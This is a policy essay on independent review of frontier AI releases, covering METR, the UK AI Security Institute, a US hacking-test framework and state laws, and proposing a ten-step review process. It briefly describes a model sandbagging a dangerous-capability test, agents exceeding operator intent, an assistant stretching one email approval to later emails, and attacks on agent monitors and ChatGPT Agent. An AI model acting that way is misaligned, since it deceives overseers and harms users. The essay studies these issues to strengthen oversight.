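The review of the August report came out 12 weeks after the report. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5.5, so METR could correct the public record but not influence that release.

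### The US framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. That week, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that the company would take part. The government finished the framework for these reviews by its August deadline. The framework is voluntary and covers only hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), so reviews under it would not check whether a model helps people make biological weapons or deceives its users.

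The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. A small group of national security agencies builds a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models meet a classified threshold. These are "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks participating developers to make those models available to it for up to 30 days before anyone else gets them.
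4. "Trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, then get early access.

The order is public, but the benchmark and the threshold are not. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a published test of hacking skill could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But it also means outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible.

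The Federation makes two main criticisms. The NSA's director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. And the government has published no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can assess whether a company deserves early access. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that the government's standards institute, NIST, publish criteria for partners. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

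These centres don't rely on money from AI developers, which is an advantage over auditors the company hires. But the Federation wants the Defense Department to choose them, and that department includes the NSA, whose standard they would be checking. This would make them much less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

The framework gives the government no formal veto, but the government has considerable informal influence. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story from July, cites two people who said that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. FedRAMP had a formal right to refuse Microsoft's product but could not make a refusal last. By contrast, the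 White House seems to have plenty of practical power but no published rules for using it.

### Britain loses access for 17 days

The UK government set up its institute in 2023 and funds it. Developers can choose whether to let it test their models, and Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a parliamentary committee found early on that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has still identified dozens of vulnerabilities through such tests. It also publishes some general results. In May 2026 it reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, as the minister responsible told Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

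In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it offered only to certain US organisations. On 22 September Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises reports that the institute would not get these models before US testers had finished with them either.

Two days later Politico explained that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official who said this was the policy "because they're American companies" and added that the US wanted to secure its own systems first.

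On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The restriction had lasted 17 days, counting from Politico's report.

The security argument has some force, because a model that can find flaws in government software is safer if few people have access to it until those flaws are fixed. But METR, based in California, had 10 business days with Opus 5.5 before its release, so the White House was not objecting to outside testing in general. The British institute now needs the goodwill of both the developer and the US government, and cannot compel either.

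### What outside reviewers have changed

The clearest public example of an outside test that changed a developer's safeguards is from 2025. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, OpenAI reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over the session and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes.

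Closer access can reveal problems in a developer's internal safeguards too. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

All of these findings are specific flaws, which a developer can often fix without delaying the launch. It is much harder to find a case in which outsiders persuaded a developer that a model was too dangerous to release. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold was closer to that kind of challenge, but it came after the fact, and it isn't clear that it changed Anthropic's mind.

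### How independent are they?

| | METR | UK AI Security Institute | US framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer agrees to work with METR | The government runs it, but developers can decline | The government runs it, but developers can decline |
| Pay | Donations, plus free use of models | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| Access | From an ordinary connection to employee-like access | Unreleased models, if the developer and Washington allow it | Covered models, for hacking tests |
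| Time before release | About two to three weeks in several recent tests | Too little for a deep analysis of GPT-6 Astra | Up to 30 days |
| Publication | Its conclusions, after the developer's edits or redactions | Some results | Benchmark and threshold classified |
| Power over release | None | None | None formally, but a lot of influence |

None of the three earns a fee from the company under review, so their pay arrangements are better than those of the Gujarat auditors before the reform. But a developer can stop working with METR, Britain can lose access suddenly, and the American testers can't easily show the public that they did a good job. None of these arrangements includes anything like Gujarat's random rechecks.

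### What the state laws require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

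Illinois's law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large developers to get an independent audit every year from 2028. Illinois is the first US state to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws require developers to disclose information, but they don't require permission to release a model. Even if they did, an annual audit would be too infrequent to review every model before release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, and a model released a month after one audit could be in use for 11 months before the next.

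### Following the rules and being safe

An auditor can ask whether a company followed its own safety framework or whether its model is safe, and the answers can differ. METR thought that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, but it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. A developer can also follow its framework and still release a dangerous model. Suppose the framework requires a test for dangerous biology skills, and extra safeguards if the model scores over 80 percent. If the model scores 60 percent because it recognised the test and held back, the framework doesn't require those safeguards, even though the model may be dangerous.

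Compliance is far easier to audit than safety, because the auditor can compare records with written rules, while methods for auditing safety barely exist. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She argues that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on the alignment tests.

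Of these arrangements, the Illinois audit seems most likely to become a certificate nobody reads. Developers will need one every year regardless of what it contains, much as software suppliers need a SOC 2 report to close a sale. If developers also choose and pay the auditor, lenient auditors will have a commercial advantage. The audit would be more useful if the auditor had to publish what it examined, which claims it could not verify and where it disagreed with the company.

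The short summaries in system cards pose a milder version of this risk. METR is careful about the limits of its note on Opus 5.5, but many people will only notice that an outsider tested the model. The American assessment has a different problem, since most people who might want to learn from it can't read it.

### Proposals for stronger powers

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the approach behind California's law. Regulators often have to choose between acting too early, on bad evidence, and acting too late. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence and gives government bodies ways to check their claims. Singer and colleagues regard the law as a first step and want California to strengthen its supply of evaluators, make sure the government gets enough information about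 serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

This makes sense for harms that a company can repair. It is less convincing for a catastrophe or for published model weights, because the most persuasive evidence might arrive too late to act on.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of British MPs, wants the government to go further. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The country has no legal power to obtain models for testing, no independent verification of safety claims and no power to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee also wants evidence of safety before release, controls on training and internal use, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. It notes that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee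 any action when government and company assessments differ. The committee believes elected governments should decide which risks society accepts.

Twelve days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. But according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, an approach that still depends on companies agreeing.

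A British law would also have limited reach, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if the US government asked a company to withhold the same model, the company would probably follow the American request over the British law.

### Secrecy, delay, expertise and politics

Developers worry that every additional outside tester could leak their secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up heavy usage. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it regards both incidents as near misses. As a precaution, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and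 they refer to it by a codename, according to METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026).

Testing can also cause harm directly. The incidents Narayan described to Parliament, in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended, included one that the British institute itself reported. These are good reasons to use a few testers with strong security, and perhaps to have them work on the developer's own systems, but developers have had serious incidents too, so the case for having no outside testers is weaker.

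Delay is easier to manage if outside reviewers start early. OpenAI gave METR a first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release, so both organizations could test at the same time. But the developer keeps changing the model, so someone has to check whether the reviewers' findings still apply to the final version.

The shortage of experts will be harder to fix. The British institute pays less than private companies, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting excellent people. The same few organisations also do many jobs. METR reviews developers, helps them write their safety policies, advises European regulators and has a partnership with the British institute. Its staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard on how independent and transparent evaluators should be, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). People also change employers. Since working on the Carnegie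 report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has gone to a California state agency and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of this is improper, but if a law required many more audits, there could easily be too few people who can do them well and have no ties to the companies.

The most serious objection to letting a government stop a release is that it could misuse the power for political ends. An administration could hold back a model because its developer had criticised the president, or give early access to companies it liked. The events of 2026 don't prove either happened, but they show how much a government can do with requests alone. A law could limit this power if it named the dangers that justify a refusal, required written reasons, set a deadline and let the developer go to court. None of these limits applied when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models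 from Britain.

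## A review process for a frontier model release

A developer can combine the practices that seem to help elsewhere into one ten-step process. Nobody seems to have tested all ten steps together, and the evidence varies a lot from step to step. In the table, "experimental" means researchers tested the idea in a controlled experiment, "observational" means they studied records of real work, and "reasoned" means the step is a plausible response to cases where something went wrong.

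| Step | Failure it addresses | Main cost | How it could become a ritual | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write refusal criteria before results arrive | People explain away bad results | A crude rule can hold back a sound model | Vague criteria, or quiet edits later | Observational, partly experimental |
| 2. Sort releases by risk, including updates | A change that looks small skips review | Some harmless updates wait | Teams learn which answers avoid a full review | Observational |
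| 3. Consult reviewers early | The design can no longer change | Time spent on projects that never ship | People treat the first meeting as approval | Observational |
| 4. Have two reviewers judge separately | One opinion sways the other | Twice the reading and more false stops | Reviewers agree informally, then write | Observational |
| 5. Assign someone to argue against release | Nobody looks for reasons to refuse | Hours or days of a skilled person's time | A performance that everyone discounts | Experimental, with mixed results |
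| 6. Name who can stop the release | Everyone assumes that somebody else will | A newcomer needs a thorough briefing | The person depends on the product team | Partly experimental |
| 7. Record every overruled objection | Warnings get lost on the way up | Slower decisions and legal exposure | Reviewers object to everything to protect themselves | Reasoned |
| 8. Attach conditions that expire | Temporary exceptions become permanent | Somebody has to verify each condition | Automatic renewal | Reasoned |
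| 9. Turn incidents into new tests | The same failure returns | A growing set of tests to maintain | Tests so narrow that they catch only the original case | Reasoned |
| 10. Retire checks that find nothing | Useless checks use up attention | The developer may drop a check for a rare defect | An annual meeting that keeps everything | Reasoned |

### Refusal criteria

People can find a reason to accept almost any result once they have seen it, as the Deepwater Horizon crew did with their pressure test. Medical researchers have tried to prevent this by declaring in advance what a trial will measure. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) reported a significant benefit on their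 main outcome. Researchers publicly registered the main outcome of all 25 later trials before publishing, and only two of those trials (8 percent) showed a benefit.

Other things changed around 2000, and the newer drugs may have been less effective. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half the trials might have looked successful.

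Registration can also become a ritual. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) analysed 15,992 test results from economics experiments and found no evidence that registration alone reduced selective reporting, often because researchers had committed to so little. Registration with a detailed analysis plan did seem to help. According to *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, researchers also changed the main outcome of a significant proportion of registered medical trials after the trials had started.

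A useful refusal criterion names the test, the threshold and what happens if the evidence is missing. "The model must be acceptably safe" names none of these, so it is useless as a criterion. The developer keeps the criterion in a dated file that the product team can't edit.

Somebody outside the product team should write the rule for stopping a release. In the experiments described in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, senior executives had to decide whether to abandon a failing new product, and most wanted to carry on. Neither better information nor letting them set their own stopping rule at launch did much to change this. A rule set for them worked better, though it did not remove the bias completely. These executives were deciding about products already on sale, but a team that has spent months on a model probably feels much the same attachment before launch.

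Criteria can also settle when testing may stop. A team that checks its results every evening and stops at the first good set will fool itself, because some evenings look good by luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, propose a rule that stays valid however often the team looks. The developer first picks a threshold, say a 10 percent chance that the next session with the model produces a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The rule works like a bet that the chance is already below that. In a simplified version:

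- The stake starts at 1.
- It grows by 10 percent after each session with no new kind of failure.
- It shrinks to a tenth of its size after each session with one.
- Testing can stop when the stake reaches 20, which gives 95 percent confidence.

With no new failures, this takes 32 sessions, and each new failure adds about 24 more. Real systems need far more testing. In simulations using about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions with 538 kinds of failure, the full method needed 3,045 sessions on average, each with a reliable label saying whether the agent had failed. When a cheaper, less accurate labeller did most of the labelling, the number of reliable labels fell to 896, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943.

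Ten percent is a loose standard, because only about a fifth of these sessions contained any failure. The method also counts a disastrous failure the same as a trivial one, and its guarantee covers only tasks like those the team sampled. It is a good way to decide when to stop ordinary testing, but it can't rule out a rare catastrophe.

### Sorting releases and starting early

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o release was an update, so a process that covers only new models would have missed it. The sorting questions should have answers that somebody can check:

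- Does the update give the model a new tool or permission?
- Did training use a new kind of reward?
- Does the model score much higher on any test of dangerous abilities?
- Will the developer publish the weights?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the update gets a full review. The developer should compare each update with the last version that had a full review, since small updates can add up to a large change. It should also fully review a random sample of the other updates to learn how often its sorting is wrong.

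Reviewers should see the plan before the final round of training. They can then ask for records or tests that the team couldn't finish in the last week, and outside testers can begin on an early version. The first meeting should produce a list of questions and no verdict, because otherwise the team will go into the final review believing it has already passed.

### Two verdicts before the meeting

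Breast screening offers good data on second opinions, because in many countries two experts read every mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first reader alone found 616 cancers. A second reader who couldn't see the first's decision found another 82, but also called back 530 women who didn't have cancer. A second reviewer of AI models would probably also find more problems and raise more false alarms.

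The value of a second review depends largely on whether it is independent of the first. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied the records of 1.12 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to call a woman back after her first screening, the second agreed 74.7 percent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 percent if they couldn't. When the first reader gave an all-clear, seeing it made no difference to how often the second agreed. That is mildly reassuring for release reviews, where the main worry is a reviewer who goes along with an approval, but screening readers don't work under the pressure of a launch date promised to customers.

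Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in the number of cancers detected when clinics hid the first reader's decision from the second, though those clinics may have differed in other ways. They also cite a Dutch study in which screening caught 83 percent of cancers when the second reader judged separately and 76 percent when they didn't, but judging separately also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. That programme had no third reader to settle disagreements.

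Seniority matters as well. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, found that second readers in north-east Scotland agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves, although this had no visible effect on how many cancers the service found.

There is decent evidence that reviewers influence each other, and weaker evidence that keeping them apart catches more defects. Separating them adds very little cost once a developer is paying for two reviewers. Each would write down a verdict, how confident they are and what they couldn't check before reading the other's review. If they disagree, the person who decides should get both originals, because a joint memo tends to understate the disagreement.

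### Arguing against the release

Even when both reviewers approve, someone should make the best case for refusing. Collins notes in *Improving deliberation* that the evidence for appointing a devil's advocate is mixed. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in earlier research, groups with a devil's advocate performed better than groups that relied on expert advice without any conflict.

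Real disagreement seems to work better than an assigned devil's advocate. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone initially favoured the same option, in others one person disagreed, and some groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer, and a member who really disagreed did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did. One possible reason, from an interview in Behavioral Scientist titled *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that it is hard to argue properly with someone who is only pretending.

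A developer should ask the people who have used the model whether they have doubts about it, and make one of the doubters the dissenter. It should assign the role to somebody else only if nobody has doubts. The dissenter also needs access to the model and enough computing time to run a test. If several dissenters in a row have not prompted any extra tests, the role has probably become a formality.

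A premortem gets a whole team to look for problems in a plan. The leader announces that the project has failed badly, everyone privately writes down every reason they can think of, and the team shares the reasons and improves the plan. This can bring out things that people were reluctant to say. *Performing a project premortem* describes a session on military planning software that led the developers to mention a shortcut they had already built, which the team adopted.

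The claims made for premortems are stronger than the evidence. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the 1989 research usually cited for them found that people who imagined an event as certain gave about 30 percent more reasons for it, but did not assess whether the reasons were any good. In a later and more useful experiment, Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, compared premortems with ordinary brainstorming. As Collins describes it, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to give a torpedo a new kind of fuse. Experts scored the teams' work and found that the premortem teams had identified more risks that were both creative and plausible, and had proposed better changes to the plan.

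Identifying a risk doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports on three studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved word puzzles. Premortems made them less overconfident, but also more likely to blame a future failure on bad luck or other causes outside their control. They were no more likely to act to improve their results. An AI team could similarly blame malicious users and unfair journalists. Each person should have to give at least one cause that the developer controls, and each serious cause should lead to a test or a change assigned to a named person.

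Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who liked premortems because they take little effort and improve plans, but did not expect them to make people abandon a plan. The premortem therefore belongs several weeks before the release decision, while there is still time to run new tests.

### Who can stop it, and on what terms

One named executive outside the product team should make the decision, with a named deputy in case that person is away. Ideally the executive is new to the project. In the experiments with failing products, a new decision maker worked slightly better than a predetermined rule, though neither removed the bias. A newcomer needs a day or two to understand the evidence, and won't help much if their bonus depends on the launch.

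When the executive overrules an objection, the record should include the objection in the reviewer's own words and what the reviewer expects to happen if it is correct. Reviewers are less likely to object to everything when they know someone will later compare their predictions with what happened. After a few years, the developer can also see how often the overruled objections were correct.

As in security reviews, permission should lapse if nobody verifies the conditions in time, and the developer should then switch the feature off. The developer can do this only while the model runs on its own service, so it has to verify that the team has met every condition before it publishes the weights.

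### After the release

Hospitals hold regular morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors discuss cases that went wrong. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a version for medical AI that covers near-misses as well as harm and tracks whether anyone made the agreed fix. AI failures can be hard to reproduce because they may depend on the model's version, its settings, hidden instructions and the exact wording of a request. A developer should save all of these as soon as it learns of an incident. A test based on the incident should then vary the details. Otherwise, the next model may pass it and still fail in a slightly different situation.

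Checks accumulate, so the developer will have to drop some, but a check that has found nothing may still be useful. If a defect turns up in one release in 50, even a perfect check has a 67 percent chance of finding nothing in 20 releases. Before dropping a check, the developer should plant an example of the defect and see whether the check finds it. If it doesn't, the developer should repair or drop the check. Otherwise, the developer might keep it but run it less often.

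### An update with a fixed launch date

Suppose a company is updating its AI assistant to do office work for hours at a time, including sending email. The company has told customers that the update will arrive on 10 June.

On 26 April the head of safety writes the criteria for refusing the release. One holds the release unless tests show, with 95 percent confidence, that the assistant takes an irreversible action without permission in fewer than one in 200 tasks. Another makes the release wait up to three working days for a new test if a reviewer puts even a vague concern in writing and no existing test addresses it. The update gets a full review because it gives the assistant permission to send email, although the product lead considers it minor. In a premortem the following week, one engineer writes a scenario in which the assistant sent a client's plans to the client's rival.

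The results arrive on 28 May and look very good. The assistant completes 81 percent of its tasks, up from 72 percent, and trial users prefer it. It took no unauthorised action in 600 tasks, which is just enough to meet the criterion.

The reviewers send in their verdicts separately on 1 June. The first approves. The second writes that the assistant seems "pushy" after a couple of hours, but can't point to anything it did wrong. In a meeting full of good numbers, she might well have kept this to herself. She also notes that none of the 600 tasks lasted more than 20 minutes.

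Under the rule for vague doubts, the company now has to run a test. The engineer from the premortem, whose job is to argue against release, helps design it. In each of 100 three-hour tasks, the user approves one email near the start. In nine of the tasks, the assistant acts as if that approval also covered later emails.

Nine in 100 is far above one in 200, so the executive can't approve the update as it stands. The product lead proposes launching on time with an assistant that can write emails but not send them, and the executive agrees. Sending stays off until the assistant passes the new test. Permission for long tasks expires on 10 July unless the team has checked whether the assistant oversteps in the same way with files. The second reviewer also wants to limit tasks to an hour. The executive overrules her, and she predicts at least one complaint about moved or deleted files for every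 10,000 long tasks.

By 10 July, complaints have come in at about a quarter of that rate, so the executive was probably right about the limit. The company turns the few complaints into new tests.

| Person | Record | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | Refusal criteria, with the reason for any later change | 26 April |
| Product lead | What has changed since the last full review, and answers to the sorting questions | 28 April |
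| Each reviewer | Verdict, confidence and what they could not check | 1 June |
| Dissenter | The best case against release, and the test it led to | 4 June |
| Executive | Yes or no, reasons, the overruled objection, and conditions with their expiry dates | 7 June |
| Head of monitoring | Complaints compared with the prediction, and new tests | 10 July |

The company was lucky that it could remove the faulty part. If the assistant had also been overstepping in ways the company could not switch off, it would have had to delay the release.

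### When the review pays for itself

Suppose an update has a 5 percent chance of a serious defect that would cost the developer $200 million. Without a review, the expected loss is $10 million. A review that catches such defects 60 percent of the time would save $6 million of that on average.

The review also delays the release by ten days at $400,000 a day, which costs $4 million. It holds back 5 percent of sound releases at $10 million each, which adds just under $500,000. The total cost is about $4.5 million, which leaves the developer a net benefit of about $1.5 million.

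With p, d and f standing for the defect rate, detection rate and false-stop rate as before, L for the loss from a defect, D for the days of delay, c for the cost of a day and S for the cost of a false stop:

net benefit = pdL − [Dc + (1 − p)fS]

This review loses money if it catches fewer than about 45 percent of defects. A ritual review that catches 10 percent loses about $3.5 million each time, not counting any harm from false reassurance. A developer may not know whether its review catches enough defects to avoid a loss, because a test with 20 planted defects gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate.

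If the review starts early enough that seven of its ten days overlap with work that has to happen anyway, its cost falls to about $1.7 million and it pays for itself at a detection rate of only 17 percent. Sorting releases by risk also matters, because a full review of an update with a 0.5 percent chance of the same defect would still cost about $4.5 million but save only $600,000 on average.

These sums leave out the defects that a team fixes because it knows a review is coming, and counting those would favour the review. They also leave out the cost of fixing what the reviewers find.

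### Harm that the sums can't handle

A one in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe also has an expected cost of $10 million, so the formula gives almost the same answer. But nobody can estimate that chance well. Showing through trials alone that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 realistic trials without a catastrophe. An estimate could easily be ten times too low or too high, in which case the expected saving from the review would be $60 million or $600,000 instead of $6 million.

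The formula also counts only what the developer would lose. If the company is worth $50 billion, it can lose no more than that, and other people bear any further losses. The review then saves the company only $3 million on average and looks like a waste of money to the company, although it still saves society $6 million.

Judging releases by their average outcome makes sense for a company that can absorb a loss, because good and bad results even out over many releases, but not when a single bad result could end the company or kill a great many people. Waiting also keeps both options open, since a developer can release a model later but can't take back published weights. For harm of this kind, it makes more sense to set a limit on the risk in advance and refuse any release unless the evidence shows its risk is below that limit. This will hold back some safe models, and the developer should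 admit that drawback openly.

### If a competitor releases first

A common objection is that a competitor whose models don't have to pass a review will release first, so the careful developer will lose customers and the world will get a dangerous model anyway.

The commercial part of this belongs in the cost of delay. In the example, the ten-day review is worth doing as long as each day of delay costs less than about $550,000. If a rival's head start raises that cost to $1 million a day, the review has a net loss of about $4.5 million. That is a good reason to start the review earlier and shorten the delay, but a defect would still cost $200 million.

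Whether holding back a model makes the world safer depends on the danger. An assistant that oversteps its permissions is the developer's own fault, and fixing it prevents that harm whatever other developers release. If the danger is an ability that every leading model will soon have, a month's delay prevents much less, though it gives people a month to repair their systems. Releasing a second dangerous model also adds risk, nearly doubling it if each model independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

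Every developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all accept it, no developer's review can block a release. Leading companies can evidently hold back sometimes. OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra while Anthropic carried on, and OpenAI later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, though outsiders don't know what it lost by either decision.

For the most dangerous abilities, one company's review isn't enough. Developers could publish the same criteria for refusing a release, so that each can see what the others have promised, but a company under enough pressure can drop a promise. A legal requirement would be harder to abandon, and it would remove most of the disadvantage of being careful because it would delay every developer it covers. But it wouldn't apply to competitors in countries that don't adopt it.
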